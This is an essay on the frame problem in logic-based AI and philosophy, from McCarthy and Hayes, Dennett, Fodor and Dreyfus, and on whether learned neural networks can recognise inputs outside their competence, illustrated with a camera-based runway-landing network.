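# The frame problem and whether learned agents recognise situations outside their competence

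## The frame problem in logic, and what a learned agent is

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, the frame problem is the question of how an agent can work out the consequences of an action without going through everything the action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969, while trying to describe actions in formal logic. Philosophers later treated it as one case of a wider question about how any agent knows what it can safely ignore. Today's leading AI systems learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, with few hand-written rules about the world, and people disagree about whether training gets rid of the problem or only changes where it arises.

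*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies one part of a system for landing aircraft by camera, a neural network that finds the runway in images from the approach. Suppose that engineers trained such a network only on images of runways in service. It would probably learn to ignore clouds, crops and parked vehicles, as the engineers want. Then the aircraft approaches a runway that the ground crew has closed for repairs and marked with a large cross. Nothing in training taught the network to respond to a cross, so it may trace the runway's outline as accurately as ever while the aircraft descends. A pilot who had never seen such a cross would at least wonder what it was for. Can a trained network similarly detect that something it learned to ignore now matters?

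The original problem is much narrower than this, and it has an exact statement.

### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

In logic-based AI, a programmer writes down facts as formulas and the program derives its conclusions from them. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has two rules for the effects of actions:

- If someone paints an object x in colour c, then x has colour c afterwards.
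- If someone moves an object x to place p, then x is at p afterwards.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden. The first rule implies that A is blue straight after the painting, and no rule implies that it stays blue when it is moved. A deduction yields only what is true in every state of affairs compatible with the premises, and these premises are compatible with a world in which moving a thing changes its colour.

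The obvious repair is to add the missing facts, which logicians call frame axioms:

- If x has colour c and someone moves it, then x still has colour c.
- If x is at place p and someone paints it, then x is still at p.

Now the right conclusion follows, but a realistic domain needs too many of these axioms. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N frame axioms. The exceptions are the few pairs where the action does affect the property, which already have rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 formulas, all too obvious to mention. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the count at about twice the product, since a property needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. They list opening a door, using the phone and electing a new prime minister of Canada among the events that don't change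 an object's colour. Somebody has to think of all these facts, and the program then has to reason with them fast enough.

McCarthy and Hayes met the frame problem when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a phone number and dials it will get into a conversation. The proof failed until they added the premise that people who have a telephone still have it after opening the phone book. Lenhart Schubert begins *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* with Hayes's 1987 summary, which says that there ought to be a succinct way to state what an action changes "without having to explicitly list all the things it doesn't change as well", but that listing them seems to be the only way.

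Two related problems arose alongside the frame problem. One, which McCarthy called the qualification problem, is that no list of an action's preconditions is ever complete. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with the rule that a boat can be used to cross a river. If it is a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Even with those conditions added, someone can think of another, such as that the boat has no leak or that there is no sea monster.

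The ramification problem is about the indirect effects of actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, a suitcase is open exactly when both of its locks are. Undoing the right-hand lock directly changes only that lock, but if the left-hand lock is already open, the suitcase opens too. A frame axiom that undoing a lock leaves the suitcase unchanged would therefore be false. So even someone willing to write out all 100,000 axioms could not work them out from each action's direct effects alone.

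### The default that things stay as they are

People seem to use a much simpler method. They assume that an action leaves a thing unchanged unless they have reason to think otherwise. This default is called the common sense law of inertia. If a program could use it too, the frame axioms would be unnecessary.

Classical logic cannot express default assumptions because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, since the old proof is still a proof. With a default, new information can overturn the conclusion. If we are told that A is blue and that someone moved it, we should conclude that it is still blue. If we then learn that they moved it into a pot of red paint, we should withdraw that conclusion. We could write this exception into the rule, but there would be others, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

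Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Raymond Reiter's version, from 1980, has a "frame default", a rule for concluding that a thing still has a property after an action if it had the property before and assuming that it still does is consistent. McCarthy's version labels a fact "abnormal" with respect to an event that ends it, and adds an axiom by which all other facts persist. It then keeps only the minimal models. A model is a complete way for things to go that satisfies the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model lacks any of its abnormalities without adding new ones.

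Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this out on a story with three events, now known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him. By the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting with a loaded gun kills, and no axiom gives waiting any effect. Two histories come out as minimal:

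| | Intended history | Unintended history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive ends with the shot | being loaded ends during the wait |

Each history breaks the default once, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other. A conclusion has to hold in every minimal model, so it follows only that the man is alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott reached the intended history by assuming normality step by step from the earliest event. They reached the other by working backwards. They assumed that he survives the shot, inferred that the gun was empty, and then inferred that it had lost its load during the wait. People want the history whose exceptions come as late as possible, and none of the logics then in print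 could express that preference. When Hanks and McDermott restated the story in Reiter's default logic, they got the same two answers. They concluded that the preference for late exceptions was the real theory of this kind of reasoning, and that the logical machinery added little to it.

For a few years this looked very bad for the whole approach, but solutions followed. In the one that Brachman and Levesque present, also due to Reiter, each property F gets a single axiom:

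F holds after action a ⟺ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make it false.

For instance, an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was a bomb going off next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. This approach takes one axiom for each property and one for each action's preconditions, so the domain with 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs about 1,100 axioms (plus some bookkeeping about names) instead of nearly 100,000.

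The frame default also came back into use. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Hanks and McDermott had never tested the original default, only a close relative that used abnormalities. One important change was to write effects as one-way inference rules instead of ordinary implications. I think this blocks the unintended history, which depended on running the shooting rule backwards from survival to an empty gun. By 2001 a program was using the default to check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. The program also handled ramifications. It needed only a rule that flipping a switch changes the switch's position, and it derived the other effects from a description of the device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", and I know of no specialist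 who now treats it as a serious obstacle.

These solutions still rest on strong assumptions. Reiter's axioms are correct only if their author has listed every way an action can change each property and if actions have definite effects. Someone must also have chosen the properties. The AI literature has no systematic account of how to do that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In practice, designers pick a fairly small set of features they consider important. If a landing program had no symbol for a cross on the runway, it would have no formula about the cross, and no logic of defaults would supply one.

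### Networks, training and distribution shift

Nobody draws up the list of properties for a learned agent. Its core is a neural network, a calculation that turns input numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel) into output numbers (such as the coordinates of a runway's corners). Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the network's representation of the input. If two images that differ only in their clouds have nearly the same representation, the clouds can hardly affect what the network computes from it.

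Training sets the weights. In supervised training, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, then repeatedly measure the error in the network's output and change each weight slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, instead of a right answer for each step. Training then makes the choices that led to high reward more probable. Developers of language models commonly use both methods, first training the model to predict the next piece of a text and later rewarding good responses. With either method, the network's output comes to depend on some features of the input and not others, according to what reduced error or increased reward during training.

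Those data come from a training distribution, which is a range of situations, each with some frequency. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the right answer. The usual methods assume that inputs in use will come from the same distribution, but the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that in practice they routinely do not. A difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. This is a covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but the right answer for any given image does not. In a concept shift, the right answers change for the same images. For example, an airport with two parallel runways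 might switch landings from one to the other, and a network that had learned to pick out the old one would then be wrong even about images it had seen many times.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An agent's competence is the range of situations in which it reliably does what its designers meant it to do. It is tempting to equate this with the training distribution, and a good deal of safety engineering has done so. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is a mistake. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

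D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. The definition mentions a particular network. Retrain with different weights and the scope will probably change, although the training distribution is the same as before.

The boundary of the training distribution does not match the boundary of a network's scope. Guérin and colleagues show this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When they brightened the images by a factor of 2, accuracy was still 80.4%, so most of the altered images were within the network's scope, although one might well place them outside the training distribution. At a factor of 4, accuracy was 37.9%. The network also got about 6% of the unaltered test images wrong, including an ordinary picture of a frog, even though these images are inside the training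 distribution by the usual convention. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often include examples that the finished classifier gets wrong.

Scope in this sense is slightly broader than competence, because a right answer can be luck. A network that answers "dog" for every photograph too dark to make out will sometimes be correct. A prediction that is correct by coincidence is not trustworthy, according to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), and competence requires reliability across a range of similar cases. The reliability needed depends on the job. An 80% success rate may be enough for sorting holiday pictures but would be far too low for landing aircraft.

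The edge of the training distribution is not sharp either. Guérin and colleagues ask at what brightness an image stops belonging to it and find no principled answer. Strictly, only the training examples are indisputably inside. The clear cases are those where no available answer could be right. For example, a frog shown to a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is outside both the network's training distribution and its competence.

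Real systems have a third boundary, the operating conditions engineers designed them for. Dario and colleagues separate it from the other two. For a landing system, these conditions might cover weather, lighting and the aircraft's position. A normal approach to the closed runway on a clear day could easily meet all of them, and the runway could still be unlike anything in the training images.

Guérin and colleagues could measure their network's scope because the test images came with the right answers, which are not available during an aircraft's approach. An ordinary classifier also has no built-in way to identify inputs far from its training data, so engineers have to add one, as the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) explains. Without it, the network trained only on cats and dogs will label the frog as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence.

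## The relevance problem: how an agent knows what it may ignore

A program with Reiter's axioms can work out that a box keeps its colour when someone moves it, but the axioms do not determine whether the colour is worth considering. Philosophers took up that question in the late 1970s under the same name, so "the frame problem" now has two meanings. The logical frame problem is McCarthy and Hayes's original problem about axioms. The relevance problem is how an agent picks out what matters in its situation without examining everything that does not. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on the kind of situation the agent is in.

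Some AI researchers resented philosophers' borrowing of the term. Hayes wrote that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, agrees that the philosophers' questions resemble the original problem only superficially, but holds that anyone who wants to explain human thought as computation has to answer them.

### Three robots and a bomb

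The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), describes a robot called R1 whose spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room, where a time bomb will soon go off. R1 finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery out, and does so in time. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 has that fact in its memory, but it never infers that the bomb will come out with the battery.

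Dennett's robot R1 has the information it needs but fails because it considers only the intended effect of its action. Dennett traces this mistake to early planning programs, which were built on the assumption that an action changes only what its definition lists. Under that assumption, the turkey stays in the kitchen when Dennett carries its plate to the table. Designers can patch this with a rule that whatever is on a plate or a wagon moves with it, and later logics handle such rules. But someone then has to decide which of an action's many consequences a robot should derive before it acts.

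The designers' next robot, R1D1, tries to derive every implication of its plan. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. R1D1's reasoning is correct throughout, but there are endlessly many trivial conclusions to draw, and it has no way to reach the important one first.

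So the designers build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off. Even if every label is right, R2D1 has to find and judge an implication before listing it, and by then it has done the work that ignoring was supposed to save. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, on the same problem in logical systems. Classical logic is monotonic, so if a programmer adds axioms about relevance, the program can still derive all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Dennett concludes that an intelligent agent must really ignore most of what it knows and select the part it uses without first going through the rest.

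An agent can easily ignore things if it doesn't matter which ones. Dennett's other example, a midnight snack, shows that an agent must also respond when something it ignored turns out to matter. He makes himself a turkey sandwich without considering whether the turkey is poisoned or the plate is dirty, but he would have acted differently if someone had told him of either problem. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, by contrast, will repeat its routine of checking its burrow until it collapses. Dennett's minimal goal is a snack-making robot that would be "surprised" by mayonnaise as hard as concrete or a beer glass glued to the shelf. To be surprised, the robot must have expected something else, even though it never considered glue.

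Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts" came fairly close to letting a program ignore what was irrelevant. They were stored stereotypes of familiar situations that directed a program's attention to certain features and let it assume that the rest were normal. Dennett thought such programs did reasonably well while the world matched their stereotypes or varied in ways the designer had anticipated. Otherwise, they typically could not recover, and a designer had to add a provision for each failure. Dennett wanted a program that could learn from its errors without a designer's help.

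### Fodor's argument

Dennett regarded the relevance problem as unsolved and was prepared to wait. Fodor drew a much stronger conclusion. His target was the computational theory of mind, which says that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations, each step depending only on their form. (He accepted the theory for some of the mind and thought it the only serious one available.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

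1. When a person forms a belief or makes a plan, anything else the person believes could turn out to be relevant.
2. So nobody can say in advance which beliefs the process will need to consult.
3. A computation can finish in a useful time only if something limits the beliefs it consults.
4. People nevertheless form beliefs and plans quickly, and mostly well.
5. So these central processes of thought are probably not computations.

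Fodor's term for the property in step 1 is "informationally unencapsulated". His model is science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere, and especially reasoning by analogy, which uses facts from a field nobody had thought relevant. To take an invented everyday example, the dates of the school holidays have no bearing on how long a drive will take unless the road goes past a beach. By contrast, he thinks computation can explain early vision and sentence parsing because they draw on a small, fixed stock of information. For step 3, he points out that a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella cannot search through everything they believe.

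Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, point out that a large store of facts need not be slow to search. If the facts are in a suitable order, each comparison can rule out half of those that remain, so the number of comparisons grows only as log₂ n, where n is the number of facts. Searching a billion facts takes about 30 comparisons. Web search engines use indexing of this general kind to find pages among billions in a fraction of a second.

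However, a search needs a search term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of searching for "banana" and "mandolin". A search engine will quickly return every page that mentions both, but the user had already decided that bananas and mandolins were relevant. Fodor therefore has to show that no process could work out which things to look up. This is much harder to establish than the claim about the size of the store, which his argument can do without.

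Other critics dispute Fodor's comparison of everyday thought with science. Steven Pinker's reply, *So how does the mind work*, objects that Fodor equates ordinary inference with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. If common sense does far less than that, there may be no gap between human thought and computational models for Fodor to explain. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends the comparison, arguing that everyday thought resembles scientific inference, though not exactly as Fodor supposed.

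Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, object with an everyday example. You are cooking for Granny and settle on osso buco, because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in the dish, and has complained that you always give her kedgeree. The decision is reasonable, even though you never thought of her once saying that you couldn't get good veal any more. People consult only some of the relevant evidence they have. So step 1 may be true of what could matter to a decision, but the process that step 4 describes uses much less. This seems to me enough to block the conclusion that thought is not computation, but it doesn't explain how people come to consult such a good selection of evidence.

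### The teacup and the spoon

Fodor summed up the difficulty as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The phrase covers two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia separates with the example of a tea-making robot. The robot keeps a database of facts about its surroundings, including where the cup and the teapot are, the room temperature and the date. When it takes the cup out of the cupboard, it must update the database. The cup's location has changed, but the temperature has not. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

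The computational question is how the robot can update its database without going through every fact in it. In 1987 Drew McDermott, who co-devised the Yale shooting problem, called the usual answer the "sleeping dog" strategy: the program changes only the entries it has reason to change and leaves the rest alone. The robot revises its entries for the cup and the cupboard but does not check for a spoon, because its goal did not involve one. This strategy saves a great deal of computation, and most symbolic AI programs used some version of it.

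The epistemological question is how the robot could determine that it had revised everything that needed revising. The sleeping dog strategy does not answer this question. If there was a spoon, the database now lists it as being in the cupboard, and no entry marks this as doubtful. The robot stopped thinking promptly, which is all the computational question required, but it stopped before correcting the spoon's location. It will discover the error only if it later looks for the spoon or pours tea over it.

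To check only the relevant facts, the robot must know which facts are relevant, and that depends on its job. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A programmer could list the relevant facts for each job, but the robot would then have to recognise which kind of situation it is in, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress.

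The question about competence developed from the epistemological question. A landing system's network does the same calculations for every image, so it will never get stuck deliberating outside the room as R2D1 did. It can still overlook the cross on the closed runway, as the robot overlooked the spoon. An agent that could tell when it was overlooking something relevant would at least have a warning that it might be outside its competence.

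### Settling for good enough

McDermott defended such shortcuts on the grounds that people make the same mistakes. A novice chess player, for example, loses a queen even though everything needed to foresee the loss was on the board. By the standard of Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, an agent with limited time and memory should not try to derive every consequence of what it knows, and stopping early is not irrational. A robot that sometimes loses track of a spoon may therefore be doing as well as can be expected.

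Fodor replied that under bounded rationality an agent has to limit what it considers, but saying where the limit should be means saying what is relevant, which was the original question. He is right that this needs an explanation, though the demand is now more modest than the one about the spoon. A theory of thought has to explain why people overlook so little that matters, in situations that no programmer prepared for them. It doesn't have to explain how people could be certain of having overlooked nothing, because nobody can be.

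Sperber and Wilson try to explain what makes a piece of information relevant. They define it as more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket and the prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because you also learn which prize you won. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent riddle about the square root of 2,207, which would give you the same information but take longer to work out.

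The mind cannot compare all possible combinations of information on this scale, because the comparison would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson think it starts with whatever is easiest to notice and relates it to whatever comes most readily to memory. Several lines of thought are usually active at once, and effort shifts from those whose effects are tailing off to those whose effects are increasing. Their answer to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking is that a person drops one line of thought when another seems likely to be more productive. Sperber and Wilson accept that some unproductive thoughts will go on too long and that some "with great hidden potential" will end too soon.

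Sperber and Wilson argue that, through evolution and learning, the things people notice most easily have come to be the ones that tend to matter. People attend to moving objects more than to still ones, and to sudden noises more than to constant ones, and on average those are better worth attending to. This is plausible, but it makes an agent's success depend on how well its habits of attention suit its surroundings. In a new kind of environment those habits may not be suitable, and the stopping rule would not reveal the problem. The agent would stop thinking about the runway in the same way whether nothing else mattered or it had never noticed the cross.

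Shanahan and Baars answer Dennett more directly. They call the design of his robot "absurd" because the robot considers irrelevant implications explicitly, one by one. Their alternative uses global workspace theory, Baars's account of what consciousness does. In this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to all of them, and a process from a quite different domain may respond. In a robot built like this, one process might keep track of dangerous objects while another planned how to move the wagon. When the workspace broadcast the plan, the first process could respond by flagging the bomb, without any central process having to examine and reject irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls.

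This is a good answer to R2D1's predicament, and it shows how a system could draw on any domain without searching them all one by one. It helps less with the epistemological question. Information about the bomb enters the workspace only if some process responds to bombs and wins the competition. If no process in a landing system responded to crosses, the cross would never be a candidate, and the system would respond as if the runway had no cross.

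### Fridgeons, grue and the problem of induction

Fodor also attacked the default that things stay as they are. The usual justification for it is that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor invented a property to show how much this depends on what one counts as a thing's properties:

x is a fridgeon at time t ⟺ x is a particle at t and Fodor's fridge is on at t.

Fodor calls a particle a "fridgeon" exactly when his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. With enough properties like this, even a trivial action changes almost everything. A logician can still write the theory down, because the effect of the switch fits in one short axiom. The difficulty is justifying the default assumption that an action leaves most things unchanged. That assumption is a good guide only with the right choice of properties, and we cannot work out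 which properties those are from the assumption itself.

Nelson Goodman had found a similar difficulty in learning from experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's simplified version, "grue" applies to green things before some time t and to blue things after it. If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations predict different colours after t. Nobody takes the second one seriously, but it is hard to say why without assuming that "green" is the better word to use.

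Sperber and Wilson reply that nothing further follows from concluding that a particle is a fridgeon. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, however, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have consequences of their own. A mind that weighs effect against effort will therefore prefer concepts that belong to some causal theory. This argument deals with fridgeons rather well but not with grue, since "all emeralds are grue" implies as much about future emeralds as "all emeralds are green" does. Sperber and Wilson themselves cite astrology, where people draw plenty of inferences from odd concepts. In the end they rely on the claim that cognition serves its biological function mostly through theories that are roughly true.

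A designer who writes axioms can leave fridgeons out of the vocabulary, but a learned agent has no such protection against irrelevant features. If two features occurred together in every training example, the agent could not tell from its data which one to rely on.

James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is just an instance of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. Both, he wrote, are problems of "justifying some inferences about the future as opposed to others". Hayes disputed this the same year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls Fetzer's view highly controversial. The view is hard to accept for the logical frame problem, because people who write axioms already believe that moving a box does not change its colour. They need a short way to state such facts, and justifying them would not shorten the list of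 axioms.

Dennett had already argued that the relevance problem is also separate from the problem of induction. Suppose that the robot R1D1 has solved all its problems of induction and assigns the correct probability to everything. It gives a probability of 0.7864 to the wagon's wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off.

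This argument shows that the relevance problem is not only a problem of induction. But Dennett stipulates that his robot has all the right beliefs, whereas a learned agent has to get its sense of relevance from its training cases. Whether it can keep ignoring what it has safely ignored so far is a question about induction, so Fetzer's view is more plausible here.

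## Dreyfus's critique: skill, background and the regress of contexts

Dennett's robots and Fodor's thinkers begin with a store of facts and have to find the few that matter. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought this starting point was wrong. He argued that people in a familiar situation seldom search for what is relevant, because they already perceive the situation in terms of what to do in it. If he was right, the relevance problem comes from a bad theory of intelligence, and an agent built on a better theory might never face it.

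Dreyfus's first attack on AI was a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND released it in 1965 over the objections of two leading AI researchers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Brey (2001) calls it the first detailed critique of AI to appear in print. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and kept revising the argument for another 35 years.

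### Rules for choosing rules

Suppose a program has to find the eyes in a picture. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus describes what this involves. Two dots count as eyes only if they are in a face, so the program must recognise the face first. It recognises a face by features such as its shape and the hair, which it has to tell apart from shadows and highlights. That depends on a wider context, since people matter in a domestic scene and clouds matter in a weather picture. But the program has to recognise the domestic scene by its relevant features too. In general terms:

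1. Which features of a situation are relevant depends on the context.
2. A program can recognise the context only by its relevant features.
3. It needs a rule to pick out those features, and which rule applies depends on a wider context.
4. The same is true of the wider context, so the program needs rules without end.

Dreyfus (2007) directs this argument at Minsky's frames in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. A frame for a birthday party lists what normally matters at one, but the program first has to recognise that it is at a birthday party. If it uses a second frame to do that, it needs a way to select that frame too.

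Dreyfus's best-known example is a bet on a horse race. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he allows that a machine restricted to the racing form (the horse's age, jockey, past results and competition) might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. Human handicappers don't know everything either, but they can recognise that such a fact matters if they come across it.

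The philosopher Charles Taylor used the example of a jockey whose mother died yesterday to argue against storing a great deal of general knowledge in a machine and tagging whatever concerns racing. A programmer who stored the fact that people often do badly after a bereavement would not think to tag it for horse races, because it bears on endlessly many other activities. If the machine instead retrieved everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it would also retrieve irrelevant facts, such as everything it knew about centaurs.

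The regress is easiest to follow in the University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), which uses the example of a jockey with an allergy. Goldenrod at the track normally doesn't affect who wins. A programmer can add a rule that goldenrod matters when the jockey has hay fever. But the program can't check every ailment against every plant before every race, so it needs a rule for when to check for hay fever, and another for when to apply that rule.

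The argument shows that recognition has to start somewhere without a rule for choosing the rule, but not that a machine cannot start there. A programmer can fix the context beforehand, as AI researchers did around 1970 with "micro-worlds" of toy blocks, though the program then fails in any other context. A program could also interpret the dots and the face together. Two dots side by side make a face somewhat more likely, a face-shaped outline makes it more likely that the dots are eyes, and a calculation can adjust both guesses until they are consistent, without first deciding whether the scene is domestic. The regress is therefore a serious problem for programs that select every rule with another rule, but it is not a proof about computation in general. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) conceded that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible, though he thought it had reached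 a dead end.

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, had already accused Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) of taking the failure of one algorithm, in his early papers, as a sign that no algorithm would work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every item, an assumption that Shanahan and Baars later criticised in Fodor. Papert also objected that Dreyfus generalised from the tiny computers of the 1950s to all digital computers, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

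Papert was right about capacity, as the later history of AI shows. He also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. But extra capacity does not by itself stop a regress, because a program that needs endless rules will never finish, however fast it runs.

### Three strands of the argument

Wheeler separates Dreyfus's case into three strands. All three draw on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and oppose the view that intelligent behaviour comes from building, storing and manipulating inner representations. Heidegger held that people ordinarily encounter things as equipment for doing something. When a carpenter is hammering smoothly, the hammer is "ready-to-hand". The carpenter is hardly aware of it as an object, and does not first perceive a wooden shaft with a steel head and then assign it a use. Someone who examines the hammer's weight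 and dimensions encounters it as "present-at-hand", an object with properties.

One part of the critique concerns the holism of significance. What a hammer means to a carpenter depends on nails, boards, houses and the carpenter's trade. Wheeler starts from the computer on which he is writing and soon reaches his office, his career, computer games, negotiations with his son about playing them, and the son's football training. The argument is that an agent guided by representations must represent its context, but the significance of anything in a context depends on a network that extends through the agent's whole life, so representing the context would be a prohibitively large, perhaps infinite, task.

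This follows only if the agent cannot use part of the network without representing all of it, which is doubtful. Almost every road in a country connects with every other, but a driver can get by with a map of one county. Dreyfus could ask how the driver knows which map to use, but he would then be repeating the regress argument, so holism adds little to it in principle.

It is more convincing as a warning to anyone who wants to write the network out by hand. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describes a precedent. Heidegger's teacher, Edmund Husserl, spent 25 years trying to spell out what people take for granted about everyday objects. The Dreyfuses report that he had to include more and more of common sense, and that at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task".

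The strand about skill is the one that Wheeler sets out most formally:

1. The representations in question are a form of knowing that something is the case.
2. A skill, which includes readiness for whatever normally turns up in a situation, is a form of knowing how.
3. Knowing how cannot be reduced to knowing that.
4. So these representations cannot explain skill.

Stuart Dreyfus supported the critique with an account of how people learn chess. Beginners follow rules about material and control of the centre. More experienced players see a weakness on the king's side, and a grandmaster sees almost at once what to do. People who think skill consists of following rules reply that the grandmaster still applies them unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to supposing that anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

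Some philosophers reject premise 3 because they think knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of moving, that it is a way to swim. But even if all three premises are true, the argument has a gap, because they concern what a skilled person knows and not the mechanism that produces the skill. A brain could produce a skill by storing and combining many facts, even if using the skill feels nothing like consulting them. Papert had warned against using introspection in this way, pointing out that nothing in his view of a clear blue sky reveals the separate receptors in his retina. The brothers met the same objection when they published their theory of skill in 1986. Critics said they had described how expertise feels, and that symbols and rules were still the only known way to produce it. The brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but Dreyfus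 later admitted that nobody had found anything of the kind.

Wheeler considers the remaining strand the most important. It begins with Heidegger's observation that people first hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and need an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. Mainstream cognitive science assumes the opposite order. David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, derives the three-dimensional shapes of objects from light intensities on the retina, and neither includes what an object is for. Significance has to be added later, through elements such as rules of relevance. If those elements are also context-free, they need further elements to determine when they apply, and so on forever. Dreyfus thinks adding the label "for hammering" to a description of a hammer doesn't help, because the label is one more fact that may or may not be relevant.

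This argument assumes that whatever the designer adds must be context-free, which is doubtful. If part of a robot operates only while the robot is making tea, it needs no further rule about when tea-making facts are relevant. Wheeler's own reply to Dreyfus develops this idea. A second problem is that Heidegger's observation is about experience. The ear still receives changes in air pressure, and Dreyfus agrees that an organism's only input is physical energy. Something must turn that energy into a perceived motorcycle, and an explanation of how it does so cannot assume that the motorcycle has already been perceived.

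### At home in a situation

Dreyfus's alternative starts with skilful coping, in which people respond to a situation from practice, without consulting rules. A person going out through a door does not normally think of it as a door. A blind man exploring with a cane is aware of the things it touches, not of the varying pressure in his palm. Dreyfus says situations "solicit" such responses. A skilled person feels something is slightly off and moves to put it right, without needing a mental picture of the goal. The person attends to the equipment itself only when this practised action breaks down.

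Skilled activity takes place against what Dreyfus calls the background, a general familiarity with things and people that lets someone find their way about in the world. Unlike a particular action such as hammering in a nail, the background has no conditions under which it succeeds or fails. Dreyfus holds that it is know-how, acquired by living with a human body among other people, and not a very large set of beliefs. He regards trying to write it all down as facts as hopeless.

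A classroom example shows how this is supposed to dissolve the frame problem. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners but attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She takes it for granted that writing on the board does not affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows". R2D1 would have put this on its list of irrelevant implications, but the teacher keeps no such list. Because she is already in the classroom and familiar with it, she never has to select the relevant facts from a neutral set.

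This describes familiar situations well, but Dreyfus explains it by saying that people respond to a change "only if in the past it has turned out to be significant". An agent like that would not respond to the cross on the closed runway, because no cross had mattered to it before.

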